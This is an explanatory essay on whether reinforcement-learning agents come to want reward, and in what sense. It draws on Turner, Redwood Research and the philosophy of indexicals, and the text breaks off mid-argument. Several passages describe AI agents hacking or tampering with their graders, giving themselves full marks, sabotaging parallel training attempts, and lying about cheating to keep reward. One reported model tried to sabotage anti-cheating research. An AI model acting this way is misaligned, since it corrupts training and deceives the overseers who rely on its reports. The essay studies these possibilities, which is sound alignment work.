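# Whose Reward Does a Reward-Seeking AI Want?

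## What is reward, and can an agent come to want it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score is called the reward. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build game-playing programs and walking robots, and it is now a standard late stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Because the score shapes what the agent learns, researchers have long worried that a capable agent might come to care about the score itself and pursue it in whatever way is easiest, even if that leaves the task undone. An agent that chooses actions because it expects reward for them is called a reward-seeker.

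People disagree about whether training produces reward-seekers, partly because the word "reward" has two meanings. In ordinary English, a reward is something a person is glad to get. In reinforcement learning, it is a number that a training process assigns to what an agent did and uses to change the agent. The technical definition doesn't settle whether the agent likes the number or even knows it exists.

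### The loop and the return

At each time step t of training, the agent observes the state of its environment, sₜ, and picks an action, aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state, and a grader (a program, a model or a person) gives a reward, rₜ. In chess, the state is the board position, the action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. In current systems, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers called weights, θ.

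Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the computation of reward as part of the environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. That assumption works well for a chess program but is shakier for an agent that can execute commands on the computer where its grader runs.

Rewards often arrive late. A player may win on move forty because of something that happened on move twelve, so training needs a way to credit the earlier move. The usual device is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow an action:

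Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If a three-move game ends in a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, the three moves have returns of 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, is one of the earliest methods for turning returns into learning, and the methods that came after it keep its core. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it, the agent plays out an episode, and the training program then shifts the weights to make actions that led to high returns more probable. With α as a small step size, the shift is:

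Δθ = α Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more probable, and the return sets how far to move. (The simplest version multiplies every action by the return of the whole episode. The one above credits each action only with what came after it.)

For example, suppose an agent has a single weight θ and pulls a left lever with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), otherwise pulling a right lever. It starts at θ = 0, where the odds are even, pulls left, and gets a reward of 1. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5, so with a step size of 1 the weight moves to 0.5 and the probability of pulling left rises to about 62%. Now suppose the right lever would have given a reward of 100. The agent did not pull it, so the 100 does not affect the update, and the agent is now less likely to pull the better lever. Much of the argument about reward-seeking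 depends on this feature of the method.

The reward enters the formula as a multiplier. The policy takes the state as its input, and the state need not include the reward, so an agent can complete training without ever observing a reward.

### Two kinds of agent

Some agents do observe their reward. The extreme case is AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which receives a stream of observations and rewards. At each step it considers every computer program that could have produced the stream so far, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It uses the weighted programs to predict the rewards that would follow each possible course of action, then takes the first step of the course with the highest expected total. No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider. But AIXI is defined to maximise expected reward,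 so it would tamper with the grader if it predicted that doing so would bring the most reward.

A language model, by contrast, has already learned to predict an enormous body of text, in a stage called pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. It then gets, say, a programming problem and writes a solution one word-fragment at a time, with each fragment counting as an action. When it has finished, a grader runs tests on the code and produces one number, the reward, which a separate program uses to adjust the model's weights. The running copy of the model that wrote the code, called an instance, typically never sees the reward, because it is computed only after the writing ends, and the next problem goes to a model with slightly different weights. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) notes that with a single reward at the end, the return is the same for every action in the episode.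 The update therefore makes the whole solution a little more or less likely, including both its good and bad steps.

Many systems fall in between. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) covers policy-based and model-based methods in separate chapters, and the model-based chapter includes agents that plan when they choose an action. A game program that searches ahead plans over something close to reward, but its search is guided by a learned estimate of how good each position is.

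"The agent wants reward" is nearly a description of AIXI's mathematics, but for a language model it is a guess about what the weights have come to compute. In a 2026 talk on what he calls the puzzle of reward, de Font Reaulx distinguishes two roles that theorists give reward, which are to supply the signals that update a mind and to be what the mind tries to achieve. A number can be used to update an agent without being what the agent aims at.

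### Turner's case against the reward-seeker

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, emphasised that gap in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He objected to the common textbook habit of describing agents as reward maximisers by definition. To distinguish a reward-seeker (his term is "reward optimizer") from an agent that merely collects a lot of reward, he considered which outcome the agent would choose. A reward optimizer reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

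His example is pizza. Someone goes out with friends after work and takes a bite, and the taste releases reward in the brain. The brain's learning process then strengthens whatever thoughts and decisions led there: that the friends are good company, that the shop is close by, that a slice near the mouth is for biting. None of these thoughts is about reward, so strengthening them makes a person who goes out for pizza. Offered the pizza with no reward signal, or the signal with no pizza, that person has learned reasons to take the pizza. If the person had instead been thinking "this will set off my reward circuitry", the same process would have strengthened that thought, and repeated often enough it would lead towards someone who cares about the signal. Turner grants that path. He denies that it is the default. (He also admits in a footnote that most people, unless hungry, would probably take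 the pleasure of pizza over pizza without pleasure, though he does not equate pleasure with reward.)

In a simpler example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in the bin, and each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so. Turner suggests calling the button's output a "cognition-updater" to avoid the appealing connotations of "reward". Later the robot works out that the button exists and what it does. By then, training has made it want to put rubbish in the bin. Pressing the button itself would only strengthen its tendency to press the button, so less rubbish would end up in the bin. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, much as people who love their dogs and know what cocaine does have a reason to avoid cocaine.

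Turner answers two existing arguments that trained agents will pursue reward. The first is that they must, because training selects agents for high reward. Turner replies that evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet few humans aim to do that. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches the goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for reaching red objects. The second argument rests on theorems which guarantee that certain algorithms converge on the reward-maximising policy. Those guarantees require the agent to explore its options thoroughly. A real agent that tried everything would soon kill itself, so Turner says the theorems have no bearing on real training.

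Turner later added that the essay concerns policy-gradient training of the REINFORCE family. He accepts that AIXI would seek reward. He thinks it would kill its makers and then wirehead forever, that is, raise its reward signal by acting on the machinery that delivers it. He expects trained agents to have some weaker, secondary desire for reward, but rejects the idea that reward is their main goal.

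### The replies

The most damaging reply concerns imperfect graders. Critics commenting on the essay pointed out that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, favours whatever policy earns more reward. Graders nearly always reward something slightly different from the task. A rater may prefer a confident answer to a correct one, or a test suite may contain a faulty test. In such cases, a system that understands its situation will earn more by doing what it expects to be rewarded than by doing the task, and training will reinforce that behaviour.

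Turner's answer relied on incomplete exploration. Suppose an agent has always received a reward of 1 for finding raspberries, and a blueberry worth 100 is placed at the end of a maze. The agent understands that if it ate the blueberry, training would make it seek blueberries and it would collect fewer raspberries, so it stays out of the maze. The reward of 100 never enters an update, like the reward on the untouched lever, and the agent keeps seeking raspberries however long training continues.

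One objection is that an agent clever enough to foresee the update can also foresee the reward, so it will go and get the blueberry. This holds for agents that plan for reward, but not for agents that act on learned preferences, which may have drifted away from what the grader rewards. How common each type is remains unsettled. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) records the writer Gwern's view, contrary to Turner's, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and calls for proofs or experiments that would show how broad that range is.

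The better objection is that the maze is one place, which the agent can avoid. If the reward departs from the task only in one extreme situation, such as seizing the grader, an agent can keep its goal by never entering that situation. If the reward departs from the task a little on almost every episode, the agent can't avoid the gap. An agent trained on human ratings can nearly always do slightly better by considering what the particular rater will like, and this small advantage recurs thousands of times. The crux seems to be whether the gap between task and reward is concentrated in one situation or spread across most episodes, and the training of language models looks closer to the second case.

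Turner has given up one of his original arguments. In 2022 he asked why a robot early in training would think about reward any more than about the blue wall of the room it was cleaning. A language model, however, learns the concept of reward, and the idea that AI systems chase it, from pretraining text about reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen thoughts about the grader that the model already has. Turner (2025), in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, accepts this and now thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely than he did before. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously, and he warns against inferring it from models' cheating. A model that hard-codes the answers to a set of tests has found an unintended solution to the task, and it may do so without caring about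 the reward.

### A claim about generalisation

The remaining question is how training generalises, meaning what an agent does in situations that its training did not cover. Suppose one coding agent wants the tests to pass and another wants reward, and in every training episode the reward is the share of tests passed. The two agents could write identical code and receive identical updates. Their behaviour would differ only later, if at all, when someone offers high reward for code that fails its tests. To say that an agent wants reward is to predict its choice in cases like that one. Inspecting the training formula can neither confirm that prediction nor rule it out.

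*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) compares this with people. Curiosity and the desire for status both helped some of our ancestors, and today they lead people into quite different careers. The candidate motives for AI systems are at least as varied. *What goals will AIs have?* (2025) lists the desire for reward alongside distorted versions of the goals that developers wrote down and proxies that only correlated with reward in training. Researchers have begun testing which of these motives best describes actual models. For instance, OpenAI has run experiments in which a grader rewards one thing and another authority prefers something else.

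### Why reward is an easy thing to want

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives the more recent argument for taking reward-seekers seriously, which doesn't assume that agents maximise reward by definition. Like Turner, it starts from the idea that training strengthens or weakens "cognitive patterns", computations inside a model that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Which patterns end up with the most influence depends on how much training strengthens them, and on other factors, such as habits left by pretraining or a bias towards simple solutions.

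Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a second model that judges the answer. Some of the tests are wrong. An agent that wants correct code loses points on the wrong tests, and one that cares only about passing tests loses points with the judge. An agent that wants reward loses nothing, since training in this set-up strengthens behaviour only through reward. Two other types of agent can perform as well. A schemer has some long-term goal of its own and earns reward now to keep its influence for later. A kludge has a patchwork of narrower wants, such as passing the tests in some cases and flattering the judge in others, that together produce the same behaviour.

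Since all three do equally well, which one emerges depends on training's inductive bias, including any bias toward simplicity. Redwood Research argues that a reward-seeker needs only one goal, which applies unchanged in every training task. The schemer also has a single goal, but it must carry the reasoning that connects reward to that goal, including the proviso to drop reward when something better turns up. If training never uses the proviso, it may disappear, leaving a reward-seeker. The kludge has no want that fits a new kind of task, whereas a reward-seeker only has to work out what the grader rewards. Each unfamiliar task is therefore another chance for training to strengthen the general motive over the patchwork. Turner raised this possibility in 2022, remarking that a broad curriculum, with mazes one day and sonnets the next, might strengthen thoughts about reward across many tasks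 while each specialised skill gained only from its own.

*Physics of RL* (2026) puts this argument into equations. Its toy model sorts training attempts by whether the agent reasoned about the grader, and tracks how often it did, how well each approach scores and how far learning in one environment carries over to others. In a single environment, reasoning about reward takes over only if it starts out more effective than tricks specific to that environment (and the tricks don't improve too quickly) or if it improves fast enough to catch up. Adding environments can let it take over where it otherwise wouldn't, provided that it transfers between them at least as well as the tricks do. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more environments it needs, and the boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. The model assumes a lot, for example that getting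 better at a task the ordinary way doesn't help an agent that thinks about its grader. It shows that the simplicity argument is consistent and that the diversity of training is the factor to watch. It also allows the opposite result, since an agent could in principle memorise the right actions for every environment and never think about reward.

Reward-seeking is a live possibility, but there are good reasons not to forecast it. Developers may use only a handful of graders, in which case a small patchwork would be enough, and a patchwork is quicker to run than reasoning about each grader afresh. Training also stops well short of the best possible policy. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without learning some cheats that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them, as with the unpulled lever. Developers also inspect their models, and a pure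 reward-seeker would reveal itself by accepting a sincere offer of high reward for harmful behaviour. An agent might instead have another simple target, such as being the version that developers deploy, whatever its score, and Redwood Research sees no special reason to favour reward over that. Reflection could matter more than any of this, since a capable system may reconsider its own motives in ways that no account of training predicts.

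The simplicity argument also treats reward as a single target, but an agent could want reward in several senses. Developers run thousands of instances of one model at once, each with its own episode and score. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) distinguishes an agent that wants reward for the current episode from one that wants it for every instance with the same weights. An agent might also want to receive reward itself, want reward to occur no matter who receives it, or want a high number in one particular place. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reporting honestly whether another copy of itself cheated. If it wants only its own reward for this episode, it will report the cheating, but if it wants reward for all the copies, it has a reason to keep quiet.

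## What could "wanting reward" mean?

Wanting a prize can mean several things. A person can want someone to win it this year, whoever it is, which philosophers call a desire *de dicto* ("about what is said"). They can want one particular silver cup to stay polished, which is a desire *de re* ("about the thing"). Or they can want to win, which is a desire *de se* ("about oneself").

The claim that an agent wants reward can have the same three meanings. On the own-reward reading (de se), the agent wants to receive reward itself. On the any-reward reading (de dicto), it wants reward signals to occur, whoever receives them. On the register reading (de re), it wants a high number in one particular place, such as a certain register (a slot in a computer's memory). An agent that does well in ordinary training tends to satisfy all three wants at once, so telling them apart requires unusual cases.

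### The shopper and the two gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, the philosopher John Perry (1979) recalls following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. He pushed his trolley up one side of a tall counter and down the other, and the trail grew thicker on every lap. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened the sack only when he came to believe that he himself was making it.

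Perry then adds mirrors to the shop. He sees a man with a trolley in the glass, doesn't recognise himself, and thinks "he is making a mess". This is a true de re belief about John Perry, but it would only make him walk faster. The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would make him stop only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again uses the word "I". Indexicals are words such as "I", "now" and "this", whose reference depends on who uses them and when. Perry argues that some explanations of action need them.

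His solution is to separate what people believe from the mental state in which they believe it. Everyone who notices sugar on the floor and thinks "I am making a mess" is in the same state, which leads each of them to check their own trolley, although each believes something about a different person. The distinction fits language models well because thousands of instances can run the same weights. If training makes the model want "that I get the reward", all the instances share one state and each works for its own score. If training instead made the model want instance A to get reward, instance B would work for A too.

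David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, extended the point from belief to desire. He imagined two gods who know every fact about the world they live in. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which god he is. Suppose both want exactly that world and no other, and neither cares which god he is. If one then came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want something more than before, but it could not be a further fact about the world, since he already wants all of them. Lewis concluded that the object of such a desire is a property the god wants to have, not a way for the world to be.

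Someone might object that there are two possible worlds, identical except that the gods have swapped places, and that each god just doesn't know which world he is in. Lewis replies that even a god who knew this wouldn't know which mountain he was standing on, because his world would still contain both.

Some philosophers doubt that indexicals matter this much. *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) denies that acting on a thing generally requires tracking the relation an indexical bears to it. Others treat the shopper as another case of Gottlob Frege's puzzle, in which someone believes something about an object under one name but not under another. Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that objective information alone cannot solve the de se cases. An astronomer can clear up a stargazer's confusion by explaining that the morning star is the evening star, but Lewis's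 god could not learn from any encyclopedia which mountain is his. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, still holds that some indexicals are essential.

Little hangs on this dispute where reward is concerned. An agent that works for whichever instance it happens to be will act differently from an agent that works for instance A, however philosophers end up explaining the difference. (Whether an agent needs a concept of itself to have a de se want is a separate question.)

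### Centred worlds and three utility functions

Stating a de se want precisely requires a point of view. Lewis takes the method from W. V. Quine, who considered a cat that is fleeing a dog and wants to be on a roof. A set of possible worlds can't fully capture this want, because one world might contain two very similar cats, one safe on a roof and the other in a dog's jaws. A description of that world alone doesn't settle whether our cat should welcome it. Quine suggested marking a point in the world, at the centre of gravity of the cat's pineal gland. A world with a point marked in this way is a centred world, and the cat wants the ones centred on a cat on a roof.

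Lewis prefers to mark an inhabitant, in case two cats could occupy the same place at the same time. Instances of a language model more or less do share a place, since a server commonly runs many conversations through the same chips at once. The marker also needs a time. Lewis describes an insomniac who knows that he lies awake all through one February night but still wonders what time it is. So a centred world is a triple (w, i, t) of a possible world w, an individual i in it, and a time t.

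Decision theory stays almost the same after this change. The agent assigns probabilities and utilities to centred worlds instead of worlds, and still picks the action with the highest expected utility.

Now let R(w, j, s) be the reward that recipient j gets at time s in world w, and let N(w, x, s) be the number stored at location x at that time. The own-reward reading gives the agent this utility function, with γ as the discount:

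U_own(w, i, t) = R(w, i, t) + γR(w, i, t+1) + γ²R(w, i, t+2) + …

The any-reward reading adds up reward over every recipient and every time:

U_any(w) = Σⱼ Σₛ R(w, j, s)

And the register reading adds up the number at one fixed location x:

U_reg(w) = Σₛ N(w, x, s)

Only U_own includes i and t, the marked individual and the marked time. Two any-reward agents rank all worlds identically wherever they are, and so do two register agents with the same x, but two own-reward agents usually don't.

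The any-reward formula leaves out the discount for a reason. Discounting starts from "now", and "now" is the marked time. An agent that wanted reward to occur anywhere, but soon, would hold a want that was partly about its own position. (Without a discount the sums could be infinite, so assume that the world lasts a finite time.)

### One choice, three answers

Suppose instances A and B run the same weights. A gets its reward from register 7 and B from register 8. A has three options, and everything happens in one step, so the discount doesn't matter. In Option 1, A does its task. In Option 2, A spends part of its effort helping B. In Option 3, A rewires itself to a new register and sets that register to 1, which leaves register 7 at 0 and B with very little reward.

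| | A receives | B receives | Total | Number in register 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option 1: do the task | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Option 2: help B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Option 3: rewire A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

If A is an own-reward agent, it picks Option 3, which brings it a reward of 1. If it is an any-reward agent, it picks Option 2, which has the highest total. If it is a register agent with x set to register 7, it picks Option 1.

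The register agent is the only one that does the task, but this depends on the numbers in this example. It would pick Option 2 if x were register 8, and Option 3 if x were the new register. Without Option 3, the own-reward agent and the agent attached to register 7 would both do the task, and an observer could not tell them apart.

If B is an own-reward agent, it hopes for Option 2 in the same table, because that option gives B 0.9. A and B then disagree about what should happen, even though they have identical weights and the same want. They disagree because that want is de se. If they were any-reward agents, they would agree on Option 2, and if they both cared about register 7, they would agree on Option 1.

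Now suppose that an own-reward agent, like Lewis's gods, knows the whole table but not whether it is A or B. Suppose also that both instances are asked which option to take, that they give the same answer because they run the same weights, and that A then carries it out. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be either instance, its expected reward is 0.55 from Option 1, 0.65 from Option 2 and 0.55 from Option 3, so it picks Option 2, as an any-reward agent would. Once it is more than about 57% sure that it is A, it goes back to choosing rewiring.

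The agreement is partly a coincidence. The uncertain agent maximises the average reward, and the any-reward agent maximises the total. These rank options in the same order only when the number of recipients stays the same. Adding a third instance with a reward of 0.3 to Option 2 would raise the total from 1.3 to 1.6 but lower the average from 0.65 to about 0.53.

### Which register?

The register reading assumes that the agent has one particular location in mind, and it isn't obvious how it could. On Lewis's account, a person has beliefs about a particular thing only if they are acquainted with it, meaning that their states depend on it in a way suited to carrying information. Lewis says we are acquainted in this sense with authors whose work we have read, and with the driver of the car ahead.

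A language model typically never sees its reward, but its weights depend on it. So the most readily available description of the reward is something like "the register that trains me".

If an agent wants a high number in "the register that trains me", its want is de se, meaning it is about the agent itself rather than a particular register. Under Options 1 and 2, that register is register 7, which holds 0.6 or 0.4. Under Option 3, it is the new register, which holds 1, at least if the rewiring reaches the training process. The agent therefore picks Option 3, as the own-reward agent does. For instance B, the same words refer to register 8.

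An address can hide the same problem. Suppose the agent wants a high number in "register 7 on this machine", and an engineer copies the agent to a second machine. Each copy now cares about a different register. Perry suggests that "that is Gilmore Lake" may mean only "what I see now in front of me is Gilmore Lake", and "this machine" likewise seems to mean "the machine I am running on".

A genuine register want needs a description of the register that doesn't mention the agent, such as a serial number and an address. An agent could learn one from documentation, much as people know of authors through their books. But register wants seem a poor fit for language models. A large training run spreads over many machines, and the variable holding an episode's reward exists briefly in whichever process handles it, so there is hardly a fixed register for the agent to care about. A robot whose score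 always appears on the same counter on the workshop wall would be a better candidate.

### Which event is the reward?

The utility functions take R as given, but R could be the grader's judgment of what the agent did, the score that a program writes into a log, or the number that the training program computes from that score and multiplies the gradient by. These usually agree, and an agent that wants reward could want any of them.

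Redwood Research describes a case in which different meanings of "wanting reward" lead to different behavior. An agent finds a bug that lets it overwrite the reward used in the training update, while the tests still fail and the logged score stays low. An agent that wants the reward used in the update will exploit the bug. One that wants a high logged score gains nothing from the bug and would do better to edit the log. One that wants the grader's approval has no reason to change either number.

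The difference between a judgement and a number is especially clear when a model grades its own work. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes a training problem in which the model produces an answer and a grade between 0 and 1, and the grade becomes its reward. A model that makes mistakes and grades honestly will average less than 1, so it would earn more by always giving itself a 1, even for nonsense. A model that did this could think its answer worthless and still give it full marks, which would satisfy it if it wanted the number. If it wanted an honest good opinion of its work, even its own, it would still have to write a good answer.

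The logged score and the number used for the update can also differ without a bug. Group relative policy optimisation, a common way of training language models, has the model attempt the same problem several times and updates it based on how far each attempt's score exceeds the group's average. If four attempts all score 0.6, the average is 0.6 and the number used for each update is 0. If one attempt could reduce the other three scores to 0, its own score would still be 0.6, but the average would fall to 0.15 and its update number would rise to 0.45. An agent would have a motive to do this if it cared about the update number, but not if it cared about its logged score. Redwood Research points out that training would favour an attempt that discovered such sabotage.

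Researchers who try to measure reward-seeking have mostly taken "reward" to mean the grader's judgement. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some picture of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what will earn the grader's approval. Their definition deliberately includes both agents that want approval for its own sake and agents that seek it to protect some other goal.

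Alex Meinke, who supervised that work, says he isn't taking a position on how the model conceives of reward. The model might think of reward as what the grader wants, what will update its weights, or the number in a certain memory location. Leaving this open is reasonable for a measurement, because the three usually coincide. But the difference matters a great deal for predicting what an agent will do once it can write to its own logs.

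### How large is the recipient?

U_own also depends on what counts as the individual i, which could be a single action, an episode, an instance, or all instances that share the same weights.

Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action, so an episode can be shorter or longer than a conversation. If trainers let a model finish a task and then reward it separately for admitting its mistakes, the conversation contains two episodes. If several conversations contribute to one project and the grader scores only the finished project, they all belong to one episode.

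Suppose an instance cheats on a coding task and scores 0.8. The trainer then asks whether it cheated. Admitting it earns 1 for the report, but the trainer lowers the coding score to 0.3. Denying it earns 0.7 for the report and leaves the coding score at 0.8. An agent that wants reward for the current episode admits the cheating, since 1 is more than 0.7. An agent that wants reward for the whole instance denies it, since the total is 1.5 rather than 1.3.

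In *Two Concepts of an "Episode"*, Joe Carlsmith warns that what engineers call an episode may not be the unit that matters. He distinguishes this "intuitive" episode from the "incentivised" episode, the period after an action over which training actively punishes the model for not optimising. If training ran from January to July 2023, the incentivised episode could be at most six months long, because no update could have responded to anything later.

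To show how the two can differ, he describes an agent that each day can either take 1 unit of reward for itself or pass 10 units to the next day's agent. Each day is an intuitive episode, and taking the 1 unit always gives that day's agent more reward. He reports that in experiments of this kind by Krueger and colleagues in 2020, simple policy-gradient agents learned to take the 1 unit, but some agents using another method, Q-learning, learned to pass on the 10 units almost 90% of the time.

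The likely reason is that Q-learning keeps a running average of the reward that has followed each choice. An agent that usually passes the reward on usually starts the day with 10 units from yesterday, so passing it on ends up with a high average. The engineers had drawn the line at one day, and the method learned across it anyway. (Which size of recipient training tends to favour is a further question.)

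The smallest possible recipient of reward is a single action. When one reward arrives at the end, every action in the episode has the same return, so an agent that cares only about its current action behaves just like one that cares about the whole episode. Their incentives differ if trainers give each step a bonus that counts only towards that step's update. While writing the first step, an agent that cares only about its current action has no reason to make the second step's bonus easier to earn.

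The beyond-episode reward-seeker of *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* is at the large end, and it is easy to mistake for an any-reward agent. Meinke describes a model that researchers had trained to cheat for reward. It then tried to sabotage research on preventing such cheating, apparently so that future instances of itself could get reward easily. He takes this as mild evidence that the model valued reward in a partly non-indexical way. But "future instances of itself" is still an indexical description. A model that cared about reward for its own weights would do the same, and so would one that cared about reward wherever it occurred.

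The example with A and B can't distinguish these two agents either, since A and B share their weights and both agents pick Option 2. We can distinguish them by adding C, an instance of a rival company's model that gets 0.1 under Option 2. A new Option 4 gives A 0.4, B 0.4 and C 0.9. The agent that cares about its own weights stays with Option 2, which gives A and B a total of 1.3, compared with 0.8 under Option 4. The any-reward agent switches to Option 4, which gives all three a total of 1.7, compared with 1.4 under Option 2. An experiment that offers reward only to copies of the model can't distinguish these agents.

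### Is a number that trains nobody a reward?

In option 3, A connects itself to a new register and sets it to 1, but the training program may still read register 7. If so, A sees a 1 while the update uses a 0. An agent that wants the number the update uses would then get 0.6, 0.4 and 0 from the three options, so it would do its task. An agent that wants to see a high number would still rewire.

The same uncertainty arises whenever developers deploy a model, since most conversations with users aren't used for training. Højmark and colleagues describe graders as "rewarding" behaviour even outside training, so a monitor watching a deployed model also counts as a grader. They say the approval that the model was tracking is undefined where there is no grader of any kind.

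Redwood Research also finds the case ambiguous and distinguishes two ways an agent might handle it. A conditioning agent behaves as though it were in training, however strong the evidence that it isn't. A non-conditioning agent gives reward less weight as training becomes less likely. Suppose developers train on one conversation in a thousand, and the agent values a full reward at 1 and being kind to the user at 0.01. The non-conditioning agent values the possible reward at only 0.001, so it chooses kindness over reward. The conditioning agent still values it at 1, so it always chooses reward.

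A number can be a reward without being used to train anything. AIXI, for example, has no weights to adjust, and the number counts as a reward because AIXI is defined to maximise it.

For a trained agent, though, it makes sense to reserve the word "reward" for the number that training uses to change the agent. A number that no training process uses is then not a reward, even if it is stored in the same register and looks the same on the screen. This definition doesn't settle what the agent wants. During training, the grader's approval, the logged score and the number used for the update mostly rose and fell together, so the agent could have come to care about any of them. If engineers disconnect register 7 from training and the agent still works to keep its value high, the agent no longer wants reward by this definition, although being trained to get reward may have given it that desire.

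## Does an agent need a concept of itself to want its own reward?

AIXI suggests that an agent can want its own reward without having a concept of itself. It pursues its own reward more single-mindedly than any real system could, yet no part of its definition represents AIXI.

### Reward that comes with the input

AIXI's reward is part of its percept, the input it takes in at each step along with an observation. When AIXI plans, a fixed course of action from the present step t to a final step m scores

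V = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (rₜ(q) + … + rₘ(q))

where the sum covers every program q that fits the history so far, ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits and rₜ(q) is the reward it predicts for step t. (The full definition also lets later actions depend on the percepts in between.)

The utility function for the own-reward reading, U_own, had to mention an individual i. V doesn't, because it sums only the rewards that arrive in AIXI's own percepts. If two AIXIs have separate input cables, the same formula defines both, but each works for the reward on its own cable because the wiring determines which rewards enter its sum.

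AIXI would plug its input into a different counter if it expected that counter to run higher, as would an agent that wants a high number in "the register that trains me". So AIXI does not have a register want with the cable as the register.

Perry described human thoughts that work similarly in "Thought without Representation" (1986). He imagined a small group of people who never leave their home, never hear from anywhere else and have no name for the place, which Perry calls Z-land. When one of them sees rain and says "It's raining", the others reach for their umbrellas. Rain in Z-land makes the remark true, yet nobody has to think of Z-land as one place among others. In Perry's terms, their belief concerns Z-land without being about it. The philosopher Beñat Esnaola points out that the two aren't mutually exclusive, and that on Perry's view the unmentioned place is still part of the thought's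 truth conditions.

AIXI's desire is about AIXI in this sense. A language model can't have quite the same desire, because it typically never sees its reward. But the conversation it sees is always its own, so if it wanted the grader to approve of "this answer", its desire would be about one particular instance. The model would not need to represent which of the thousands of running instances that was.

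### Two terminals

The Z-landers would need a concept of Z-land once they could hear about rain elsewhere by telephone. Similarly, an agent would need a concept of itself once it learned facts that could be about either itself or other agents.

Suppose an agent sits at one of two identical-looking terminals and has a complete description of both. Terminal 1 gives a reward of 1 for pressing left and nothing for pressing right. Terminal 2 gives 0.4 for pressing right and nothing for pressing left. Like Lewis's two gods, the agent knows all the facts about its world but doesn't know which terminal is its own. If it is equally likely to be at either one, its expected reward is 0.5 for pressing left and 0.2 for pressing right.

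Each desk also has a number plate under it, and looking at the plate reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. An agent that looks will then press the correct button, which earns 0.7 on average, or 0.6 after the deduction, so it should look. To see why, the agent has to treat "which terminal am I at?" as a question with two possible answers. An agent that thinks like the Z-landers can't consider that question, because "here" never appears in its thoughts and so it can't be unsure where "here" is.

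AIXI does handle this case. A program that simulates the room must also specify which terminal's screen to print, because its output has to match AIXI's percepts. AIXI therefore considers at least two programs that differ only in that instruction, and it calculates that looking at the plate increases its expected reward. Each program amounts to a centred world. AIXI still has no symbol for itself, but its hypotheses contain a variable for where its percepts come from.

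A real agent can't search through every program. It needs to store "I am at terminal 1" as a reusable belief, so that it can use anything it later reads about terminal 1 to decide what to do. For a language model, the equivalent of the two terminals might be a log file that lists scores for several instances. A model that wants its own score to be high has to work out which row is its own.

### Two continuations

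Suppose that at noon an engineer will copy an agent onto two machines, left and right, and delete the original. That morning, before the copying, the agent chooses between two arrangements. Under Gamble, the left copy gets a reward of 1 and the right copy gets nothing. Under Split, each copy gets 0.45.

AIXI assumes that it has a single stream of percepts, so it treats the copying as uncertainty about where the stream will continue. Its choice then depends on a detail of the programming language, the relative lengths of the programs for "left" and "right". If they are equally long, Gamble is worth 0.5 and AIXI picks it. If the program for "left" is one bit longer, it gets half the weight of the other, so Gamble is worth 0.33 and AIXI picks Split.

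The agent at the terminal lacked a fact, but the agent before noon may know everything about the engineer's plan and still have no answer to "which copy will I be?" U_own adds up the rewards that individual i receives at later times, and after noon there are two candidates for i. An explicit self-model lets the agent represent a rule for counting the copies' rewards, for example that both copies count in full, that each counts for half, or that neither does, but it doesn't determine which rule to use.

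People rarely face this problem. Morgan observes in *Temporal indexicals are essential* that an agent lasts through many times and has to choose when to act, whereas no agent is spread over several agents, so none has to choose which of them to act through. That is true of humans, but a program about to split comes close to being an exception.

### Do the sceptics' arguments cover desire?

Some philosophers think the first person matters much less to action than Perry and Lewis supposed. Cappelen and Dever made this case in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) and defend it in *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (2017). In one example, a gunman is about to shoot François, who ducks under a table. The usual explanation is that François thinks "he is about to shoot me" and wants to avoid being shot. They think a complete explanation is that François believes François is in danger, wants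 François to be safe, and believes ducking will keep François safe.

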